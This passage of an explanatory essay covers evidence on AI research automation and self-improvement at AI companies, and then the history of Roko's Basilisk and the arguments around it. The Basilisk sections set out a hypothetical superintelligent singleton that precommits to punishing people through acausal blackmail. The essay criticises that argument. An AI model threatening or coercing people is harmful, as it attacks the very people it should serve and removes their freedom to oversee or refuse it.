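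Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the shortage. In the summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they point out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need, and could continue to do so. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from an experiment of a fixed difficulty, but not if they have to test ideas at the scale of the newest model. Better algorithms make that model more capable too, and a test at its scale still uses the same share of the chips. The benefit therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Researchers already predict some features of large models from much smaller ones. If AI researchers kept getting better at this, each large experiment would matter less.

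Human work could also become the scarce input. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the whole process is only ten times as fast, because the rest stays as slow as before. A company whose AI did nine tenths of its research would face this limit until the AI learned to do the remainder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem, with better technology both making AI labour cheaper and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper labour cannot remove the limit unless capability also improves, since a million copies of a system that can't choose a research direction still can't choose one. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

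*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) combines more of these inputs. It separates the computing power that runs AI researchers from the computing power for experiments and for training, and adds data as an input to AI capabilities. An AI company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among these uses, so the chips running 20 million artificial researchers would not be available to test their ideas.

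### How long the loop could last

Most of the critics dispute the third premise, and in particular the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers called the argument's most crucial assumption. They question whether each improvement makes the next one at least as easy, and for how long. They do not deny that people will build AI. Hanson accepted that a wider variety of minds would probably appear within a century, More expected human-level AI, and Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence.

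Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because growth has to stay fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. He describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Physical limits make such growth hard to sustain. For example, engineers have already made transistors only about ten atoms wide, so they cannot keep shrinking them for long.

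He is right that a short period of fast growth would not prove that the growth will last. But Eth and Davidson defend weaker claims than those in Bostrom's model. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a constant r of 1.2 gives a thousandfold gain in a little over six years. Even that gain requires returns to stay high through ten doublings, and nobody has evidence about the later ones.

Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, exponential growth in computing power has led to at best linear improvement.

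For chess and Go, the conclusion depends on the scale. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly by its rating, but its odds of winning grow exponentially. Chalmers warned that an argument which works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Using r avoids part of this problem, because efficiency can be measured by the computing power needed for a given task. The problem returns when a gain in efficiency is used to run one cleverer researcher instead of two of the same ability as before. A thousand mediocre mathematicians might never find a proof that one brilliant mathematician could, but Chan and colleagues treat the two uses as equivalent, which they concede is questionable.

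If the loop is real but short, its acceleration may hardly matter. Suppose AI researchers can make their software 32 times as efficient before they run out of improvements, and the first doubling takes 12 months. The full gain then takes 48 months at r = 1.2, compared with 60 months at a steady pace. Hanson's one-off gain, here the jump in speed when AI takes over the research, could matter much more than the feedback he doubted. If automation immediately made progress five times as fast, the same 32-fold gain would take less than ten months. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds this initial jump, and the distance to the limits of software, to Eth and Davidson's analysis.

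Once the software was close to its limits, further progress would again depend on new chips, power stations and experiments in the outside world, as More expected. By then, the loop might have produced a superintelligence, or only an enormous number of AI systems about as capable as human experts. Rivals could also catch up more easily. A company that started six months late could make the same 32-fold gain and reach the same limits, unless the leader had used those six months to stop it.

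## Whether an intelligence explosion is near

By the end of 2026, AI agents were doing much of the daily work of AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, and Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Nobody had shown that this acceleration could sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems alone can keep progress speeding up while all outside inputs, such as researchers and chips, stay the same. A company can double its pace without meeting that condition. How soon anyone meets it affects how many people alive today could face the AI Roko described.

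### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rates its research work on a scale from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI works with full autonomy. At level 3, agents do large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and join the pieces together. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

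Anthropic reported these shares itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is also a matter of judgement. If researchers learned to trust the agents with longer assignments, the share that Claude leads would rise even if the research went no faster. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that an average can also make a loop hard to see, because AI might lead every task in one line of research while people still direct most of the others.

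In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result. It used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

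OpenAI also compares how long its agents run with how long its researchers work. In mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and by November for 5.7. This ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, and not how many researchers the agents could replace. Starting ten agents on the same problem raises the ratio by the same amount whether a researcher uses all ten answers or throws away nine.

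OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025. That is closer to a measure of progress, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to train a larger model.

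### Task lengths, and why they are now hard to measure

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, offers a measure that does not depend on what companies report about themselves. It gives models tasks and times skilled people doing the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is one hour if it completes half of the tasks that take people an hour. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this was useful because models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary benchmark, and scores on the next, harder one are not comparable. Human time puts a ten-second question and an eight-hour research problem on the same scale.

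The time horizon depends heavily on the choice of 50% reliability. METR initially estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its horizon at 80% reliability was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A company can use an agent that fails half the time if checking an answer takes much less work than producing one, which is often the case for a small program but seldom for a research project.

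In 2026, METR's tasks became too short to measure the latest models reliably. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and it considers longer estimates unreliable with its present tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs enough tasks that are too long for the model to complete reliably. Making them is slow and expensive because somebody has to spend several days on each one to establish how long it takes. Estimates below 16 hours were already uncertain. The range for Opus 4.5 extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too little data.

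Before that point, models' time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, though recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. A three-month project takes roughly 500 working hours, which is five doublings from 16 hours. If the trend continued from spring 2026, models would reach that length in late 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2029 at the slower one. In a September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that put the automation of months-long AI research projects in mid-2028. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

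These dates rest on the assumption that research is like the test tasks, only longer. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can score, but researchers often have to decide what question to ask. Anthropic wrote in *When AI Builds Itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies.

### The doubled pace at Anthropic

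Anthropic's own evidence at first pointed to a smaller effect. In September 2026, the company reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report released with the model) that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi.

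From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic, studying data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing employees. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. After considering other evidence, METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

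METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, raising the pace to about 1.7. On those central estimates, Anthropic's September statement could still be true as worded. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had probably already crossed the line that its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told investors in a 2 November filing that it might soon cross that line.

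The result depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. METR included three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October. thezvi concedes that with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The index may also exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

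Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and wording, and partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

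Both figures could still be right. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes about twice as fast. Making that 55% instantaneous would raise the speed-up only to 2.2, so further large gains would have to come from the other 45%. Some of that remaining time is waiting for people. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, until someone replies, and The Decoder writes that human code review has become a new bottleneck at the company.

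Few people can check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but accepts free use of the companies' models.

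METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to exaggerate how fast it was improving. But it also has reasons to understate its progress, since its safety policy attaches consequences to dramatic acceleration.

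### From faster to self-sustaining

A twofold speed-up could be Hanson's one-off gain, with no further acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, gives the condition for acceleration to sustain itself. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, the rate at which researchers find new improvements changes in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The acceleration sustains itself if these two effects add up to an increase of more than 1% in the rate. For example, if past discoveries alone raise the rate by 0.4%, the help from AI has to add more than 0.6%.

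To apply this to real data, Cunningham and his co-authors measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if one more point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated that the actual gain since coding agents appeared was about 9%. The shortfall is considerable, because over ten points a gain of 9% per point compounds to a factor of 2.4, while a gain of 15% compounds to a factor of 4.0.

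They call the 9% a back-of-the-envelope figure. It relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and METR has found such reports unreliable. If the engineers exaggerate, the true return is lower. But there is ample evidence that the return has been rising lately, and the authors say their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, also worked on METR's assessment, which appeared seven weeks after the paper. The two do not conflict, since METR's assessment finds that progress is faster, and the paper finds that the feedback was probably still too weak to keep it accelerating without more people and chips.

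Chan and colleagues similarly write that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Their source is an earlier version of the same economics paper, so this is not independent confirmation. The group includes senior people at rival companies and leading academics, which shows that such people take the possibility seriously but does not make the estimate more precise.

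Direct evidence about what agents can do alone is limited. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Chan and colleagues mention a more successful automated system, which thought of ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a leading conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences themselves, and the reviewers had less reason to know where the question was difficult than the original authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study. These two failures and one modest success fit METR's finding that AI could not yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model.

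In *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam examined the laboratories' published data and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's post reports rising success on the tasks its researchers set, so the conclusion depends largely on which tasks one counts. Naam wrote in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic's unreleased models, which make his skepticism harder to defend, at least for Anthropic.

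*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against expecting sudden change. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products people build with them and from the adoption of those products, which they expect to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them, which took about forty years. Like More's objection, this applies more to the wider economy than to a self-improvement loop inside an AI company. Their warning that benchmarks differ from real work applies more directly to that loop. Passing a bar exam is different from a lawyer's daily work, and an AI that gets better at well-specified research tasks may not get better at choosing which tasks to do.

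### Dated forecasts and what they date

Ray Kurzweil is one of the few forecasters who give a date for a singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects machines to pass a demanding Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell them from people in conversation, by 2029. He sets the singularity in 2045, when he thinks the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Vinge's window, which was for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, has four years left.

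The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when the intelligence explosion itself will happen. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines their forecasts, predict when two kinds of general AI will arrive. "Weakly general" AI is a single system that can, among other things, pass a version of the Turing test and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stricter kind must pass a harder version of the test and assemble a model car. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when most members of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

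| Forecaster, and when | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% likely by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
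| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision (a goal) | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (forecasters with strong records) |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. A company could automate its AI research years before any system outperformed most architects, judges and psychotherapists, and long before a robot could build a model car. But the forecasters also disagree about what will happen, because an intelligence explosion in 2027 that quickly led to superintelligence would probably meet the panel's standard well before 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results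 suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's goal. Pistillo and colleagues rely partly on it to support their claim that the companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without human direction or approval between 2027 and 2028. But OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision, which would make it much less autonomous than the agents in that claim.

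The earliest predicted dates have also shifted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while his group was writing its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a date that moves by several years and back again in twenty months depends heavily on the latest few measurements, and the next few could move it again.

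### What would show a self-sustaining loop

The clearest evidence would be progress that keeps accelerating while inputs stay fixed. Suppose a company kept its staff and chips constant and measured how long each doubling of software efficiency took. If successive doublings took 12, 10 and 8 months, that would be strong evidence of a loop, while a steady 6 months would be faster progress without one. In practice companies keep buying chips, so an outsider would have to estimate how much of the progress the new chips caused. That requires knowing how fast a company's algorithms are improving and how it divides its research budget among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists both among the most important unknowns.

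*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Suppose an improvement makes one generation of models 10% better at research than they would otherwise have been. If the number is 0.8, the next generation is 8% better and the one after it 6.4%, and the effect dies away. If the number is 1.2, the gains are 12% and 14.4%, and the effect keeps growing. Estimating the number would require tracing how much of each gain carries over into the next model and how long each cycle takes.

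A self-improvement loop would also be more plausible if agents began choosing productive research directions and completing tasks of a day or more without human help. Increases in the share of code written by AI or in agent running time would be weak evidence, since both are already high and neither measures discoveries. Gains on problems outside the benchmarks would be stronger evidence, because without them the models might only be getting better at the narrow tasks that developers use to measure them.

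Even good measurements might detect self-amplification late. A system can enter the self-amplifying state before any acceleration is visible, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. In the example above, the gains after one generation are 8% and 12%, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

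## What Roko argued in 2010

Roko's Basilisk takes up one paragraph of "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", a post about charity that Roko published on LessWrong on 22 July 2010. RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site that has often criticised LessWrong, describes the post in its article *Roko's basilisk*. Roko believed the Singularity Institute's work was the most important thing in the world, and asked how a good altruist could give it everything without feeling guilty about neglecting the people at home. He had in mind real donors whose partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money.

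The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contains the Basilisk. In that context, the argument describes another burden on altruists, a future in which people who gave something are treated worse than people who never cared.

Roko, an intern at the institute, did not invent the idea. According to RationalWiki, people there were already discussing something like it that July. In March, another LessWrong writer, Stuart Armstrong, had published a post on acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts the blackmailer's policy. Armstrong drew on what Yudkowsky had said at a decision theory workshop.

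### The AI that Roko had in mind

The AI in Roko's post follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky had proposed CEV in 2004 because nobody can write down exactly what people want, and because what they want changes. An AI that permanently enforced the common moral opinions of 1700 would have protected the slave trade, and today's opinions may contain equally bad mistakes.

Yudkowsky's answer was to give the AI a procedure, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), instead of a list of values. The AI would work out what everyone would want if they knew more, and act on the wishes that agree. For example, if a patient asks for a drug without knowing that she is allergic to it, her extrapolated wish is for a different drug. CEV applies this idea to all of humanity and to every subject, including morality.

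Nobody has turned CEV into a working program. Yudkowsky has called the proposal "obsolete as of 2004", but in 2010 people on LessWrong still discussed it as the plan for a safe superintelligence.

Roko's argument is disturbing because the AI in it is benevolent. More than 150,000 people die every day, so the better the AI's values, the more it would regret any delay in its creation.

But benevolence also makes the punishment harder to explain. Roko conceded that it was unjust, calling it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians judge an act by its total effect on welfare, so they might accept a cruel threat that saved enough lives. An AI following CEV would make such a threat only if people, on reflection, would want it to. Yudkowsky thought they would not, because torture and blackmail conflict with ordinary human values. Roko's argument therefore assumes that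 humanity's extrapolated wishes are utilitarian, or close to it, which the CEV proposal leaves open.

### What the paragraph contains

Roko described an "ominous possibility" that, after a positive singularity, the singleton "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to bind oneself to a policy in advance. Roko thought a CEV-following AI might make such a commitment "if it were an acausal decision-maker", meaning one that takes account of links between decisions even when neither decision causes the other.

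Oddly, the policy could punish someone who had done more good than a person it spared. Suppose three people each had $10,000 to spare in 2010. The first had never heard of existential risk and spent the money on holidays. The second knew about it and gave $3,000 to reduce it, and the third gave all $10,000. Of the three, the AI would punish only the second.

Roko was inconsistent about how many people the AI would punish. He began with everyone who knew about existential risks but didn't give everything they could to reducing them, then guessed that the future would be "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of current donors. He also thought that giving more out of fear might not help. Someone who reasons that way is "even more likely" to be a target, presumably because the threat works on them.

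In popular versions, the AI usually tortures a simulation, a computer-generated copy of a person who may have died long before. The paragraph that LessWrong and RationalWiki both quote does not mention simulations. It contrasts the "fun and plenty" awaiting people who currently ignore the problem with the suffering of current donors, which reads most naturally as a forecast about people who live to see the singularity. The evidence that Roko wrote of punishing simulations is secondhand. It comes from RationalWiki's paraphrase of the post, in which the AI copies people to predict their behaviour and then punishes the copies. RationalWiki adds that Roko did not use the argument that you might already be such a copy, which Armstrong had published that February.

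The retellings changed other parts as well:

| | Roko's paragraph | Common retellings |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Potential donors who know about existential risks | Anyone who has heard of the AI |
| Their offence | Giving less than all their disposable income to reducing those risks | Not helping to build the AI |
| The penalty | Punishment, "a living hell" | Torture, often of a simulated copy |
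| The lesson | Do not build this kind of AI | Help to build it |

### What Roko wanted people to do

Roko had one proposal for donors and another for the people who hoped to build the AI. The first relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which everything physically possible happens in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko thought donors who firmly resolved to give any winnings to AI research would have kept their side of the bargain with the AI for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

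The trick does not raise more money on average. If a one-dollar ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million, the average donation across all branches is 50 cents, half of what the buyer could have given directly. The trick protects the buyer only if the AI credits them in every branch for a donation made in very few of them, and it is unclear why an AI that wanted more donations would accept that.

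His second proposal was to change the AI's goal. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, quotes an exchange from the comments. The commenter Gerard wrote that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates instead of more donations. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob" and wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to threaten people who were reducing existential risk.

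Bensinger attributes the common misreading to a mistake about conditionals. Roko argued that if people built an AI based on CEV, it might punish them for giving too little. Someone who is sure that such an AI is coming may conclude that they should give everything, but Roko concluded that nobody should build it. Bensinger adds that the writers who describe the Basilisk as a fundraising argument never name anyone who used it that way.

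Gerard's remark is also a problem for Roko's argument, because if the threat would turn people against the AI, it would make a positive singularity less likely, and the AI would have no reason to adopt the policy. Roko's evidence that the threat could work was that one person at the institute had been worried enough to have "terrible nightmares", which shows that the idea could frighten someone but not that it could increase donations.

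### The argument in eight premises

Roko did not number his premises, and he left some of them unstated. The full argument, including the conclusion that later writers drew, runs:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. It is a singleton, so nobody can stop it from doing what it wants.
3. It wants to have existed sooner.
4. It can tell who knew and did not help.
5. It can reach those people, either alive or as simulations.
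6. People living now can foresee its policy.
7. It gains by carrying the policy out.
8. So people who know all this should give everything they can.

Roko stated the first two premises as conditions. He claimed only that if a positive singularity happened, the resulting singleton might behave this way. He gave no date, though the date matters to premise 5. Many of the forum's 2010 readers would still be alive if a superintelligence were built in 2045, but one built in 2200 would presumably need simulations or some way of reviving the dead.

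The word "sooner" in premise 3 comes mainly from later summaries. Roko describes the AI's aim as raising the chances of a positive singularity, which is about whether the AI comes to exist at all. The two aims usually call for the same donations, but they can conflict. For example, someone who cared only about success might accept a delay of decades for safety work that someone who cared only about speed might skip.

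Premises 4 and 5 are implicit, because an AI cannot punish donors it cannot identify or reach. Premise 6 is implicit in the word "incentive", since a policy that nobody foresees cannot influence anyone. Premise 7 depends on the AI's decision theory, and Roko indicated this with his condition about acausal decision-makers.

The last line is a conclusion that Roko did not endorse. It belongs in the list because it makes the argument frightening to people who accept the seven premises.

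### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky replied on 24 July, according to the anthropologist Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). He called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out its threat. He added that the sensible policy was to ignore all acausal blackmail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking in such detail, or even he himself, knew enough to be in danger.

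According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the comments within four hours. He wrote in his notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, as he hoped.

In 2014 Yudkowsky denied on Reddit that he had believed in the Basilisk, though someone who read only the first reply could reasonably have thought he did. He wrote that it had been obvious to him that no AI based on CEV would torture people for having heard of Roko's idea. He worried that some unknown variant might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up, since nobody gained anything from reading about such ideas. He had also been shocked that someone who thought he had found a harmful idea would immediately publish it.

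Yudkowsky wrote this four years later, when the affair had become an embarrassment, so he had a reason to play down his earlier fears. But the notice from 2010 supports his account, because it already included the caveat that the whole argument might be wrong. His first reply fits the later account less well, since he warned in it that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do harm. He probably rejected Roko's version but took the general danger seriously. He has since called the deletion "a huge mistake".

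The ban lasted a little over five years, until October 2015. Moderators occasionally removed whole discussions, most of which consisted of arguments against the Basilisk, so readers who were frightened by it lost the material most likely to reassure them. Some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help, and the editors created a separate article partly in response.

One member protested against the ban by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator censored a post. The aim was to provoke a harmful regulation and so slightly raise existential risk. Forum members took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

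Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He returned briefly a few months later to say that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He estimated the probability of the harm at roughly one in 500. If the harm requires all of the first seven premises, that figure implies an average chance of about 41% for each, given the ones before it. That is generous, because several of the premises concern the private reasoning of a mind that does not yet exist.

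### How the story spread

Members at first called the piece "the Forbidden Post". A member called cousin_it introduced the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, after another member had compared the idea to David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988). In the story, vandals paint walls with an image that kills anyone who sees it. Yudkowsky later used the story to defend himself, pointing out that the people who paint the image are the villains and the good characters try to erase it.

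Because members could not discuss the post on LessWrong, outsiders learned about it mostly from RationalWiki. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor there wrote that the forum's members believed the idea was too horrible to discuss, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." LessWrong says the claim was inferred from Yudkowsky's comments and notes that RationalWiki's editors long thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's AI programme. By 2021, RationalWiki's article explained that Roko had wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV, but its introduction still presented the Basilisk as a reason to support projects like Yudkowsky's.

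In July 2014, *Slate* published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that at least some members accepted everything the Basilisk requires. Bensinger objected that Auerbach had not shown how many, if any, did. Auerbach described the ban more accurately. He wrote that Yudkowsky had imposed it because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the Basilisk to exist. Yudkowsky gave much the same explanation the following month.

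### How many people took it seriously

The best available numbers on the Basilisk come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey of current and former forum members. About 1,500 respondents said they knew what the thought experiment was.

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%), who thought its conclusions fail for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
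| Have you ever felt anxious about it? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%), who said they worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%), who said they worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

The share of respondents who believed the argument was probably even lower than the 5% who called it correct. Eight of those 75 people had said they had heard of the Basilisk but did not know what it was, and almost any survey gets a few joke answers. But more than a quarter of respondents saw something right in the argument, so the common claim that members simply dismissed it is a little too strong.

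Most of the worry was brief. Of about 1,500 people who gave the longest time they had spent worrying, 93 chose a day or more, and eight chose more than a month. More than half reported worrying for at least a few seconds, although only a fifth had reported any anxiety, so some probably counted time spent thinking about the puzzle as worry.

In the survey, people who had worried about the Basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. That does not show that fear caused the donations, because people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to give to MIRI and to worry about the Basilisk. Respondents who thought the argument was correct gave $6,601 in total, about 5% of all reported donations, which is close to their share of the respondents.

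RationalWiki warns that the survey's respondents were self-selected, so the percentages may not represent the community. The survey also took place six years after the post, by which time the people the post had hurt most may have left. RationalWiki reports that some members suffered severe distress even though they considered the idea silly, and that others tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no AI could reconstruct them. It also names one public defender of the idea, Michael Anissimov, formerly MIRI's advocacy director, who wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take it seriously.

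A later believer was Ziz LaSota, the leader of a group known as the Zizians. Christopher Beam profiled her in the *New York Times* in July 2025, in an article about killings connected with the group. Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* quotes LaSota's statement, from Beam's article, that "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's argument, in which a benevolent AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world.

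## Whether a future AI would carry out the threat

Suppose everything Roko assumed about the singularity comes true, and in 2060 a superintelligent AI runs the world. It knows that a man in 2010 read about threats to humanity's survival and then spent his spare $10,000 on a boat. Punishing him will not move the $10,000 into AI research in 2010, so the AI seems to have no reason to hurt him. It also seems to have a reason to leave him alone, because punishing him would use energy and computing time, and a benevolent AI would have to count his suffering as a loss.

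Ordinary punishment can influence later behavior. Jailing a thief, for example, may discourage other thieves. Roko's AI wants people to help create it, but it is created only once, and by the time it can punish anyone, that has already happened, so the punishment cannot deter anyone. Roko wrote that the AI might have precommitted to its policy, but it could not bind itself to anything before it existed.

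If this is right, premise 7 of Roko's argument is false, because the AI gains nothing by carrying the policy out. The objection relies on causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act only by the effects it is expected to cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes the rule as "Choose the action with the best causal effect." CDT is the most popular decision theory among specialists, but Roko had a rival theory in mind. The rival theories grew out of a puzzle about two boxes.

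### Boxes, copies and a ride out of the desert

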